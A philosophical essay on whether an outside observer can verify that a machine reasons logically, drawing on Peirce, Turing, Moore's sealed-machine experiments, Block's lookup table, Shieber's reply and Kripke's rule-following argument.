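# Can an outside observer verify that a machine reasons logically?

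## What it would mean to verify that a machine reasons logically

Logic studies which conclusions follow from which premises. Machines have done part of this work since the nineteenth century, and computer programs now search for mathematical proofs and check them. Verifying that such a machine reasons logically means establishing, on better grounds than its makers' assurance, that it correctly identifies which conclusions follow. The outside observer may be a person or another machine, but either must use reasoning to judge the logic of the machine being examined. This looks circular, and whether it makes outside verification impossible depends partly on what the observer is trying to establish.

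Early logic machines left some of the reasoning to their users. The English logician William Stanley Jevons built one in 1870, and Allan Marquand of Princeton later built a better one. The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce described how they worked in *Logical Machines* (1887). A user of Jevons's machine keyed in premises about at most four letters, and the machine displayed every combination of those letters that the premises allowed. In Peirce's example, the premises are "All D is C" and "All C is B". Eight of the sixteen combinations remain, and each one that contains D also contains B, so all D is B. The machine displayed only the combinations, and the user had to find the conclusion in them. Peirce thought this was much harder than drawing the conclusion without a machine.

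### A machine that judges inferences

A hypothetical machine, M, also takes this last step. It receives some premises and a candidate conclusion in propositional logic, the part of logic that deals with whole statements joined by "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". It prints only "follows" or "does not follow".

Suppose a user enters the premises "if the pump is running, the light is on" and "the pump is running", and the candidate conclusion "the light is on". M prints "follows". Logicians call this form of inference modus ponens: from "if P then L" and P, conclude L. It is valid, meaning its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are true. Validity does not require true premises, so the inference is valid even if the pump is off.

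A truth table shows why the inference is valid. It lists every way the basic statements could be true or false, and shows whether each compound statement is true or false in each case. In propositional logic, "if P then L" is false only when P is true and L is false.

| P (pump running) | L (light on) | if P then L |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
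| false | false | true |

Both premises are true only in the top row, and L is true there too, so the inference is valid. Swapping the second premise and the conclusion gives "if the pump is running, the light is on; the light is on; so the pump is running." In the third row, both of these premises are true and the conclusion is false, so M should print "does not follow".

Truth tables settle every question anyone can put to M, but they grow quickly. Each new letter doubles the rows, so twenty letters need 1,048,576 of them and a hundred letters need about $10^{30}$. Nobody will write that table out, and logicians have another method, which is to give a proof in a formal system. A formal system is a fixed language with axioms and rules, in which the symbols alone settle whether a text is a proof. Take a system whose only rule is modus ponens, and the premises P, "if P then Q" and "if Q then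 R". A proof of R runs:

1. P (premise)
2. if P then Q (premise)
3. Q (from lines 1 and 2)
4. if Q then R (premise)
5. R (from lines 3 and 4)

Someone who doesn't know what P, Q and R stand for can confirm that each line is a premise or follows from earlier lines by the rule.

A formal system can have bad rules. It is sound if it accepts only what is true or follows from its axioms, and consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. A system can be consistent without being sound. If we add a rule to ordinary propositional logic that lets anyone write down the letter P without premises, the new system is unsound because P can be false. It is still consistent, because everything it proves is true in the truth-table rows where P is true, and no contradiction is true in any row. Soundness alone does not make a system useful, since M would never accept an invalid inference if it printed "does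 not follow" every time.

A prover is a person or machine that searches for a proof. A proof checker is a program that decides whether a given text is a proof in a given formal system. The checker's job is much easier, because it only has to compare each line with the lines before it, while a prover has to find the lines. Peirce asked how anyone could build a machine to find the 70 or 80 very simple steps that prove a certain theorem about ten straight lines in a plane. Checking the finished steps would not raise this difficulty. M is not a proof checker, because nobody gives it a proof. It also shows no proof of its own, so an observer who wants to know whether M is right has only its verdicts and whatever they can learn about its workings.

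### Three claims about M

"M reasons logically" could mean any of these:

- **M's answers are right.** Every verdict M has printed is correct.
- **M computes the function "follows from".** A function pairs each possible input with one output. This one pairs each set of premises and candidate conclusion with the correct verdict. M computes it if M would print that verdict for every input in its language, including all the inputs that nobody will ever enter.
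- **M infers.** M gets from the premises to its verdict by reasoning from them, and not in some other way.

M's answers so far could all be right even if M doesn't compute the function. Suppose M answers correctly for up to four premises but drops any after the fourth, and its users have never entered more than four. Then someone enters five premises, P, "if P then Q", "if Q then R", "if R then S" and "if S then T", with T as the candidate. M drops the last premise and wrongly prints "does not follow".

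This M need not be broken. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave otherwise than it was designed to, from errors of conclusion, in which it outputs something false. An M built to hold only four premises makes an error of conclusion while functioning as designed. A correctly designed M can also make an error of functioning because of a burnt-out contact. Turing pointed out that philosophers like to discuss abstract machines, which by definition cannot malfunction. An observer who shows that M's design computes "follows from" must therefore also show that the physical M works as designed.

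M could also compute the function without inferring anything. If M handled only four letters, users could enter the premises (taken together) as one list of the combinations they allow and the conclusion as another, like the display on Jevons's machine. Each of the sixteen combinations is either on a list or off it, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible lists and about 4.3 billion pairs of lists. At one bit per answer, the correct answers for all the pairs fit in about half a gigabyte. Someone could work out the answers once and store them, and M would only have to look them up. M would then compute "follows from" correctly for every pair in its small language, but it is natural to think that whoever filled in the table did the inferring.

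How much weight that thought deserves depends on what inferring is, and Peirce gave two different answers. In 1887 he held that a reasoning machine needs only a relation between its parts that matches the relation in the argument. If event A is linked to event B, and B to C, then A is thereby linked to C. In that sense, he wrote, every machine is a reasoning machine. But in *Reasoning and Instinct*, an undated manuscript, he held that genuine reasoners are ready to re-examine their method and improve it. On this view, a machine that runs on a fixed principle and would not correct a defect in itself is not strictly a reasoning machine, even if it could correctly work out every possible conclusion. Any assurance that its conclusions are correct has to come from people's critical examination of it. The half-gigabyte M has some claim to reason by the first standard but none by the second, though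 its verdicts are the same either way.

Inferring does not guarantee right answers, either. A tired student infers, and gets some of the exercises wrong.

### The central argument

The case against outside verification begins from the modest claim that M's answers are right:

1. To verify M, an observer must judge that its conclusions follow.
2. The observer can judge this only by reasoning.
3. The observer's verdict is worth no more than that reasoning.
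4. The observer cannot establish the reliability of their own reasoning without using it.

So the observer verifies M only by taking their own logic on trust.

An observer can't avoid the first two premises by using an answer key, or a second machine that M has to agree with, because somebody still has to judge that the key or the second machine is right. And "the key has 'follows' here, M printed 'follows', so M is right" is itself a small piece of reasoning. Using a truth table also takes reasoning. With the table for the pump and the light, someone has to note that these are all the rows, find no row with true premises and a false conclusion, and conclude that the inference is valid.

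The third premise needs some care. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume granted that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are certain, but said that people make mistakes when they apply them. He also observed that a mathematician trusts a proof more each time he goes over it, and more still when his friends approve it, and that merchants rely on the way they set up their accounts as well as on the accountant's skill. So an observer's verdict on M can be much more reliable than one pass of the observer's reasoning, but no more reliable than all the reasoning that went into it, including the judgment that the friends who checked it are competent and that they agree.

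On the fourth premise, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote in 1785 that using reasoning to prove that reason does not deceive us is like settling whether a man is honest by asking him. Alston made the point more precise in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). He called a source of belief "basic" if any otherwise cogent argument for its reliability must draw premises from that source, and he thought it plausible that deductive reasoning is basic in this sense.

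If all four premises hold, the observer has to trust their own logic, but M can still fail the test. Suppose M accepts the inference from "the light is on" back to "the pump is running". An observer who relies on ordinary logic will find the counterexample in the third row of the table and reject M.

### The premise that would rule verification out

To reach the stronger conclusion, that nobody can verify M at all, the argument needs something more:

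5. What rests on something unverified is no verification.

Suppose the observer had verified their own reasoning. By (4), they used that reasoning to do so while it was still unverified, so by (5) they verified nothing. Their reasoning therefore remains unverified. Any verdict on M relies on that reasoning, so by (5) the verdict is not a verification either. Without (5), we could conclude only that the verdict depends on the observer trusting their own reasoning.

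Ordinary practice gives premise (5) some support. If an inspector passes a boiler using a pressure gauge that nobody has calibrated, people will reasonably say that the boiler still needs an inspection. Philosophers have defended related principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* discusses Stewart Cohen's principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. Cohen's wording allows the person to gain both pieces of knowledge at the same time. Premise (5) is closer to a stricter version, which requires the person to know first that the source is reliable. As the encyclopedia explains, the stricter version threatens to lead to general scepticism, because people ordinarily learn that a source is reliable by first finding that some of what it tells them is true.

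*Is Epistemic Circularity Bad? (2013)* argues that if this kind of circularity were vicious, nobody could give a cogent argument for the reliability of anything, such as a car. That consequence is very hard to accept, and the boiler case doesn't force anyone to accept it. The inspector's gauge is suspect because the inspector could have calibrated it against something else and didn't. Reasoning is different because nobody has a second faculty, independent of reasoning, to calibrate it against.

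Alston also argued that demands of this sort never end. He was discussing perception, but his argument applies here too. Suppose that meeting a condition is never enough to justify a belief, and that the believer must also be justified in thinking the condition reliable. The two requirements then form a new condition, to which the same demand applies, and so on. Meeting the condition has to be enough at some point, and Alston asked why that point should not be the first. Peirce accepted that the regress never ends, since the last act of criticism is always open to criticism, but he found assurance in the continuing willingness to criticise and inquire. On his view no verification is ever finished, whereas premise (5) counts only finished ones.

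### Turing on being the machine

If outside observers face this difficulty, perhaps the machine itself is better placed to verify its reasoning. Turing considered a similar view in 1950, though about thinking in general, when he answered the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing wrote that, in the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, and that nobody else would be justified in taking any notice of the machine's report.

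Turing did not hold this view himself, although Scientific American's *Can the Turing Test Help Us Know Whether a Machine Is Really Thinking?* presents it as something he acknowledged. He replied that, by the same standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man, which is solipsism. He allowed that solipsism might be the most logical view, but said that it makes communication difficult and that people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing endlessly. He expected most of Jefferson's supporters to give up the objection rather than accept solipsism.

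The reply also works against premise (5). The argument stays the same if we replace M with a colleague, so anyone who uses (5) to show that M is unverifiable must say the same of every mathematician whose proofs they have approved.

The extreme view counts most against the claim that M infers, if inferring involves some inner experience, but little against the claim that M's answers are right. Turing's paper includes a sample exchange in which a witness is asked to add 34957 to 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. A reader can find the mistake by doing the addition, without being the witness or knowing whether it is a person or a machine.

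## What an outside observer can learn by testing the machine

One wrong answer shows that a machine makes mistakes, as the incorrect sum in Turing's example does. Right answers show only that the machine can answer the questions it was asked, and the observer usually wants to know about the others too. If the machine is simple enough, the observer can test it on every possible question.

Suppose a device has five on/off switches and one lamp, and the lamp depends only on the current switch settings. Five switches have $2^5 = 32$ settings, and the lamp may be lit or unlit for each, so the device could be computing any of $2^{32}$ functions, about 4.3 billion. Each new setting the observer tries halves the number of candidates, so $k$ different tests leave $2^{32-k}$. After 31 tests, two candidates remain. They differ only on the untried setting, so the 32nd test decides between them.

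The observer now knows the device's whole function without having opened it. They had to use their own logic, as everyone does according to the central argument. They also needed to know that only the current setting affects the lamp, which is a fact about the inside of the device that the 32 tests can't establish.

### Memory, length and M's twin

Suppose the device also contains a counter that reverses the lamp after the thousandth use. The observer could test all 32 settings 31 times, a total of 992 uses, and get the same results each time without discovering that the device will get everything wrong after use 1,000.

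Even if M has no such counter, no finite list of tests can cover every problem, because a problem can have any number of premises of any length. If M is right about every problem, a twin machine could print the same verdict as M for problems of up to 10,000 symbols and the opposite verdict for longer ones. An observer whose longest test had 9,000 symbols would get the same results from both machines. A test with 10,001 symbols would expose this twin, but not one that goes wrong only above 20,000 symbols. For any finite set of tests, some possible twin would pass them all. The philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus" function similarly matches addition only for small numbers.

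The twin is a realistic possibility. It needs only M's program and one extra instruction that checks the length of the problem. Ordinary programs also go wrong when a problem outgrows the space their programmers set aside for it, as did the M that dropped every premise after the fourth.

### Moore's experiments on sealed machines

The mathematician Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that every observer of a sealed machine is in this position. His machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the current state and the next input together determine the next state. The observer chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but not the states.

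Moore showed that for any such machine, and any finite experiment on it, a different machine would have given the same record, although some further experiment would tell the two apart. To see why, suppose the experiment took $k$ steps. Someone could build a machine that imitates the original for $k$ steps, counting them as it goes, and then does something else. This machine needs more states than the original, but the record puts no limit on the number of states. Experimenting on several identical copies doesn't help, because the observer still has to stop each experiment at some point.

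The situation changes if the observer knows a limit on the number of states. Take a machine with one button and one lamp, and suppose it has at most two states. It can behave in only six ways:

| First three readings of the lamp | What the lamp does after that |
|---|---|
| off, off, off | stays off |
| on, on, on | stays on |
| off, on, off | keeps alternating |
| on, off, on | keeps alternating |
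| off, on, on | stays on |
| on, off, off | stays off |

No two rows start with the same three readings, so the observer can read the lamp three times, pressing the button between readings, and then predict every later reading. Three readings are too few if the machine might have three states. After "off, on, off", the lamp might keep alternating, stay off, or keep repeating those three readings, and the observer needs five readings in total to find out which. For a one-button machine with at most $n$ states, $2n-1$ readings are always enough.

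If a machine has two buttons and the left one sends it into a state that it never leaves, an observer who presses left first will never learn what the right button would have done. To rule this out, Moore assumed that the machine can get from any state to any other. He also assumed that no two of its states behave alike. He proved that an observer who knows this, along with the possible inputs and outputs and a limit on the number of states, can identify the machine's behaviour by a finite experiment.

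A reset switch that returns the machine to its starting state would also solve the problem of irreversible choices, and it makes it easy to calculate how much testing is needed. With two buttons and at most $n$ states, the observer can try every sequence of $2n-2$ presses. An ordinary computer has billions of bits of memory, but even seven bits give 128 states, so each sequence is 254 presses long and there are about $3 \times 10^{76}$ sequences. Cleverer experiments are much shorter for many machines, but they don't help much with a machine that works like a combination lock. For example, a machine with 128 states can be built so that its lamp lights only after one particular sequence of 127 presses. Each press completes at most one such sequence, so the observer may need about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ presses to light the lamp.

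An experiment can also destroy the information the observer wants. Suppose a machine starts in state A, B or C, and the lamp is off in all three. The left button takes A and C to the same next state, and the right button takes A and B to the same next state. For any two of these states, one of the buttons may still give different results. But if the machine started in A, an observer who presses left first can never rule out C, and one who presses right first can never rule out B. Moore proved that for some machines, no single experiment can reveal the starting state, even though for every pair of states there is an experiment that distinguishes them.

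### What 3,000 right answers are worth

An observer who can't test everything can still estimate how often M errs. Suppose they draw 3,000 problems at random and M gets them all right. If M were wrong about one problem in a thousand, its chance of doing this would be $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.0497$, just under 5%. So the observer can say, with 95% confidence, that M's error rate is below about 0.1%. The 95% means that a machine with a higher error rate would fail this test at least 95 times in 100. It isn't the probability that M's error rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on how likely that was before the test. Halving the error rate the observer can rule out takes twice as many tests, so showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million problems, all answered correctly.

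The estimate holds only for problems drawn in the same way as the test problems. Suppose users enter each problem as two lists of combinations, as they did with the half-gigabyte M, but with six letters and therefore 64 combinations. The conclusion follows if every combination on the premises' list is also on the conclusion's list. If the observer fills in both lists by tossing coins, each combination has a one-in-four chance of being on the first list and missing from the second. The conclusion then follows with probability $(3/4)^{64}$, about one in 100 million. A machine that always prints "does not follow" would almost certainly pass 3,000 of these tests. Its error rate on such problems is tiny, but it would be wrong about every valid argument in a logic textbook.

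Drawing problems at random can also miss M's twin. There are infinitely many problems, and their chances of being drawn must add up to 1. So whatever the method of drawing, there is some length beyond which all the problems together have less than a one-in-a-million chance of coming up. A twin that fails only beyond that length is wrong about infinitely many problems, yet its error rate is below one in a million.

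The calculation also assumes that M doesn't change. If M contained a counter that changed how it answered after the 3,000th use, the 95% figure would not apply to its next answer.

### Questions the observer cannot answer

Someone also has to mark the 3,000 answers, and a computer can fill in a truth table for twenty letters but not for a hundred. For some problems, an observer can check M's answer without being able to solve the problem themselves, by using an interactive proof, a method that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985. The observer exchanges messages with the machine, makes some choices at random, and accepts a small, known chance of being fooled. In some of these proofs, the observer knows the right answer to each question they ask because of how they made the question.

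The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, gives an example about graphs. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose a machine claims that two graphs with thousands of points are not isomorphic, and the observer has no practical way to work this out. They can proceed as follows:

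1. The observer secretly picks one of the two graphs by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels, and sends the result to the machine.
2. The machine replies with the graph that it takes the shuffled copy to have come from.
3. The observer compares the reply with the coin toss.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a capable machine can always answer correctly, because the shuffled copy matches only one of them. If they are isomorphic, the copy matches both, and the machine can only guess. Its chance of guessing right $k$ times in a row is 1 in $2^k$, which for twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

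The observer doesn't need to know how the machine works, however powerful it is, as long as the machine can't find out how the coin landed. But this verifies only one claim about two graphs. The machine may still be wrong about the next pair, or about every graph with more than a million points.

### Block's lookup table

Tests of M's answers do not show how M arrives at them. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to argue that no behaviour, actual or possible, is enough to show that a machine is intelligent. He was discussing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In an hour-long test, people can type only a finite number of different conversations, so Block imagined programmers listing all those in which one party's replies are sensible. Each time the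 judge types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

This machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block thought it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) traces the idea of such a machine to a brief 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy.

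The half-gigabyte M is a small machine of the same type as Block's, and anyone could build it. Block's would have to be vastly larger, because on the rough estimate he considered, an hour's conversation allows about $10^{1500}$ strings of sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, which is fair because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But size matters a great deal to an observer who wants to know whether a real machine is a lookup table.

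### Shieber's reply

Shieber accepts that Block's machine, which answers from a lookup table, is conceivable, so passing a Turing test can't logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that a long enough series of tests can still give overwhelming statistical evidence that a machine is not such a table. He compares the Turing test to an interactive proof but does not claim that it is one in the mathematical sense.

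His first step is from the conversations that took place to all those that could have. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. If the judge draws $k$ of them uniformly and independently, the probability that it responds sensibly in more than three quarters is below $e^{-k/16}$. For 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in $10^{27}$. (For 300 the formula gives about 1 in 140 million, although Shieber's paper has 1 in $10^{10}$.)

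The second step concerns storage. A table can be small if it covers only the conversations in the test, but one that covers half of all possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber estimates from physics that the accessible universe can hold at most $10^{184}$ bits, which he rounds up to $10^{200}$. Since $\log_2 10^{200}$ is about 670 and English carries about one bit per character, a table for conversations of about 670 characters, less than a minute of talk, would fill the universe. Even if the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, a table for conversations of about 4,000 characters would fill it.

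Block suggested that a lookup table might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that the holographic principle in physics limits the information in a region by its surface area, however finely matter divides. Applying this principle lowers his estimate of the information the universe can hold to about $10^{120}$ bits.

The same reasoning applies to M. A complete table for lists over $n$ letters needs $2^{2^{n+1}}$ bits. That is half a gigabyte for four letters and about 2.3 million terabytes for five. For nine letters it is about $10^{308}$ bits, well over the higher of Shieber's limits. So an M that answers every nine-letter problem correctly can't be looking up its answers in a complete table.

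### How much the reply depends on

The observer can't try every nine-letter problem, so they have to sample. M is harder to judge this way than a conversationalist, because almost any random string of letters would be a bad reply in a conversation, but M has only two possible replies, and a coin toss would be right half the time. If the observer fills in nine-letter lists at random, a machine that stores nothing and always prints "does not follow" is wrong about only one problem in $10^{64}$. A high score rules out a table only if no simple rule could have produced it, so the observer has to choose problems on which such rules fail.

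Shieber's calculation also requires uniform and independent draws. He acknowledges that real judges choose each question based on earlier answers, and says this could in theory make errors much rarer. Errors could also be more common if judges tend to ask similar things, because a table that covers the usual questions can do well in their tests despite being far smaller than one that covers half of all possible conversations.

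The answers must also come from the machine itself. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes part in two Turing tests at once and passes each judge's messages to the other. Both judges have a sensible conversation, and the program needs almost no storage. Similarly, the machine could be a box with a hidden wire to a logician in the next room. People who didn't run the test also have to trust whoever did, because a transcript can be made up and a questioner can choose questions they know the machine handles well.

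If the observer rules out a table, M might still be a program that runs through the 512 combinations for nine letters and checks each one against both lists. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and allows that some other argument against the Turing test might succeed. His limit on storage does not exclude some other machines Block had in mind, such as a computer that simulates a person's neurons, or a hybrid that combines a small table with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords.

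The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that finding a lookup table inside a machine would settle whether it reasons, either. If a computational model of the human mind is possible, an automatic procedure could rewrite it as an enormous table without anyone composing the replies. McDermott argues that we could not then simply assume that the table lacks the original program's mental states.

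McDermott also points out that judges who compare notes might catch Block's machine, because the same table governs all its conversations. Comparing notes wouldn't help with M, since any good logic machine gives the same verdict when two people enter the same problem. Timing wouldn't help much either. A person needs longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, but a table can store a suitable delay with each answer.

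### What the observer must know about the inside

An observer who has worked out the right answers can check M's past verdicts without knowing anything about how it works inside. To judge its other verdicts, they must assume that M has no hidden counter or other memory that will change its behaviour, or at least that a known limit on its states makes a thorough enough search possible. Estimating an error rate for those verdicts requires the first assumption, even though an error rate allows for some mistakes. To credit M with the answers, the observer must also assume that nobody else is supplying them.

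More testing can't remove the need for such assumptions, since Moore's result also applies to longer records. Shieber gets his limit on storage from physics. Block argued that any such condition concedes his main point, because it concerns what happens inside the machine. Block is right that the evidence for the limit doesn't come from the transcript, which is consistent with a table of any size.

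But the observer can close this gap in their knowledge, unlike the gap in the central argument. If they suspect that M contains a counter, they can open M and check.

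## Whether anything about a machine fixes which function it computes

Suppose an observer opens M, finds no hidden counter, and goes on to learn every physical detail of M, until they can predict what it will do in any situation. An argument in Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) suggests that they still might not know which function M computes, because the physical details may not determine it.

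### Plus and quus

Kripke's main example is a person doing sums. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57, and a friend now asks them for 68 + 57. They answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that they have always used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

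If the sceptic is right, someone who wants to go on using "plus" as before should answer 5. Every sum they have ever done fits both functions. The sceptic can always move the threshold to a number that a given person has never reached, so it doesn't matter that most people have added larger numbers than these.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants a person full access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour, and asks which of these facts makes it true that they meant plus. If they can't find one even then, there must not be one. The sceptic isn't claiming that 68 plus 57 is 5, or that people misremember their past sums. The person might appeal to a general instruction, such as "count out two heaps, push them together and count the result". But the sceptic can say that "count" also had a deviant meaning,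 on which the combined heap always counts as 5 if either original heap had 57 or more things.

### The same doubt about M

We can invent a logical counterpart of quus. Say that a conclusion "quollows" from some premises in either of these cases:

- the problem has at most $10^{200}$ symbols, and the conclusion follows;
- the problem has more than $10^{200}$ symbols, and the conclusion does not follow.

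If Shieber's estimate of how much the universe can store is right, nobody could ever write down one of the longer problems. So every correct verdict that M ever prints will fit "quollows from" as well as "follows from". The earlier case involved a second machine, M's twin, with something extra inside it, whereas this one involves two descriptions of what M itself computes.

Kripke applied his argument to machines in a footnote to the book, where he was explaining Wittgenstein, and at greater length in a 1984 lecture, where he was speaking for himself. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs the lecture from a transcript. In the lecture, Kripke gives three reasons to reject the obvious answer to the doubt, which is that M computes the function whose values it is disposed to print.

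First, M's dispositions cover only part of the function it is supposed to compute. Kripke thought it realistic to compare brains with finite automata, which, like Moore's machines, have a limited number of states. A finite automaton can add numbers of any length if the digits arrive in pairs from the right, because it only has to remember whether to carry one. But it cannot multiply numbers of arbitrary length, or do all of M's job. Suppose the premises assert or deny each of $n$ letters, and the candidate conclusion is one of those letters. There are $2^n$ possible lists of premises. If M has fewer than $2^n$ states, two different lists must leave it in the same state. These lists disagree about at least one letter. If the user then enters that letter as the conclusion, M must give the same answer in both cases, although the conclusion follows in only one.

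If computing "follows from" means getting every input right, no physical machine computes it for a language with unlimited letters. The half-gigabyte M avoids this problem because it stores an answer for every input in its small language.

Kripke's second point was that physical machines run programs imperfectly. Contacts burn out, and eventually the whole machine stops working. So even if M's program, which is abstract, gives the correct verdict for every input, M itself may not. Suppose one of the half-gigabyte M's memory cells fails, and from then on M prints "follows" for a pair of lists where the correct verdict is "does not follow".

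Kripke points out that whether this M is malfunctioning depends on what it should be doing, which Burgess calls the most crucial point in the whole discussion. If M should compute "follows from", the failed cell is a fault. But another function differs from "follows from" only for that one pair of lists. If M should compute that function, it works perfectly now and was faulty before the cell failed. So we can't show that M still computes "follows from" by saying that it would do so if it weren't malfunctioning.

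A commenter on a 2012 blog post by the philosopher Edward Feser made a similar point about fuses, which are designed to blow even though blowing looks like a failure. Turing's distinction between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion also assumes that we know the machine's design.

### Buechner's circle, and a way round it

Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, presents the difficulty as circular. To work out which function a machine computes, an observer has to idealise its behaviour by setting breakdowns aside. But the observer can't tell what counts as a breakdown until they know which function the machine computes.

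Buechner takes this to refute functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. Functionalists often compare the mind to a program. A mechanical adder that turns a gear and an electronic adder that sends a pulse can both be carrying a one. If nothing physical determines whether either machine is carrying a one, the comparison can't explain what makes it true that a brain is adding.

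Buechner later extended the argument to computers in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018). He considers it stronger than a weak scepticism, which would allow that some source of evidence could settle which function a machine computes. In *Two New Philosophical Problems for Robo-Ethics* (2018), he describes a computer that is operating normally if it computes one function and breaking down if it computes another. On his view, someone has to stipulate which function it computes.

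An observer who wants to use M for logic can stipulate that its function is "follows from" and still check whether M departs from it. Burgess allows that "malfunctioning, considered as an implementation of program T" arguably expresses a physical property, although plain "malfunctioning" doesn't. So an observer could establish that M prints the correct verdict for every problem of up to 10,000 symbols, as long as its voltage stays within certain limits and all its contacts conduct. This claim doesn't refer to what M is for, and it covers every problem that most users will enter. It leaves open whether M computes "follows from" or some other function that agrees with it over that range.

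### Whether a rock could compute "follows from"

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued on different grounds for a more sweeping conclusion in *Representation and Reality* (1988), that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. The philosopher John Searle similarly wrote in 1990 that the wall behind him was implementing the word-processing program WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

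Suppose that M, given the premises about the pump and the light, passes through the states A, B, A and C, and prints "follows" when it reaches C. Meanwhile, a rock lying in the sun gets steadily warmer, so its temperature is never the same twice. Let "A" stand for the rock's temperatures in the first and third minutes, "B" for those in the second, and "C" for those in the fourth. Under this mapping, the rock passes through the same states as M in the same order, and ends in the state that corresponds to "follows". If D is the state in which M prints "does not follow", we can use "D" instead of "C" for the fourth minute, and then the rock ends in the state that corresponds to the opposite verdict.

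The philosopher David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a mapping like this covers only what happened. To implement M's program, the rock would also have to make the right transitions in situations that didn't arise. If the user had left out the second premise, M would have printed "does not follow", but the rock would have warmed up just the same.

Chalmers found that this requirement isn't strong enough. An object with a clock and a dial can meet it for any automaton without inputs, because someone can assign the automaton's actual run to one setting of the dial and its other possible runs to other settings. He therefore also required that each part of a program's state, such as the contents of a memory cell, correspond to a separate part of the object, and that these parts affect one another as the program requires. A rock is very unlikely to have parts that do this.

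This seems a good answer to the claim about rocks, but a machine can still fit more than one description. Suppose one of M's components gives a high voltage when both its inputs are high, and a low voltage otherwise. If high stands for "true" and low for "false", the component computes "and". With the meanings swapped, its output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "or". It makes all the right transitions under both descriptions, including those that never come up. The symbols on M's keys and the words it prints help to settle which description to use for M as a whole, but they get their meaning from the people who use them.

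In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer defends the simple mapping account and concludes that implementing a computation is never an intrinsic property of a physical system, because it depends on an observer ascribing the computation to the system.

Chalmers's requirements don't exclude "quollows from" either. M makes the same transitions whichever description we choose, and neither description is true of M for problems too long for it to hold. A machine with a burnt-out contact also fails to make some of the right transitions. Anyone who says that it still implements its program must mean that it would make the right transitions if it were working properly, which again raises Kripke's question of what counts as working properly.

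### Idealised dispositions

Kripke's critics have looked for a further fact that would favour "follows from" as the function the machine computes. In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) argued that a minor addition to the standard account of computing a function is enough to avoid circularity.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn defends dispositions by arguing that a glass is disposed to break if someone strikes it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, M might be disposed to give the correct verdict on problems it will never be able to hold. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri just as it is now, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain, they might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this doesn't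 show that they now have the potential to become world champion.

Machines do somewhat better than people here, because an engineer may be able to add memory to M without changing its program. If M then judges longer problems correctly, that is good evidence that only a lack of memory limited it before. But an observer can run this test only with as much memory as somebody can build, and the threshold in "quollows" is far higher than that.

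C. B. Martin and John Heil suggested that a disposition can be present even though something blocks it. A fire in a grate may be disposed to burn the house down, although a sprinkler would put it out first. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird (2007) reply that this is most plausible when the obstacle is external, like a loud noise that makes someone forget to carry a digit when adding. When the obstacle is permanent and built in, the disposition is missing. Someone who takes the enzyme lactase with their milk may still be lactose intolerant, but a person whose own body produces the enzyme is not. M's limited memory is a built-in obstacle unless someone can extend it.

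The disposition that fixes a machine's function might belong to one part of the machine, but there has to be a principled reason for choosing it over the machine's other dispositions, such as its disposition to wear out. Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem. They consider a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display, whose processor is naturally described as able to add any two numbers, limited only by the display and memory. They ask why the processor alone should determine what the calculator does, rather than the processor and memory together. Without any memory, the processor may only be able to add one pair of digits at a time, which hardly looks like adding long numbers. They think the problem may have an answer, but say that, to their knowledge, no defender of dispositions has begun to give one.

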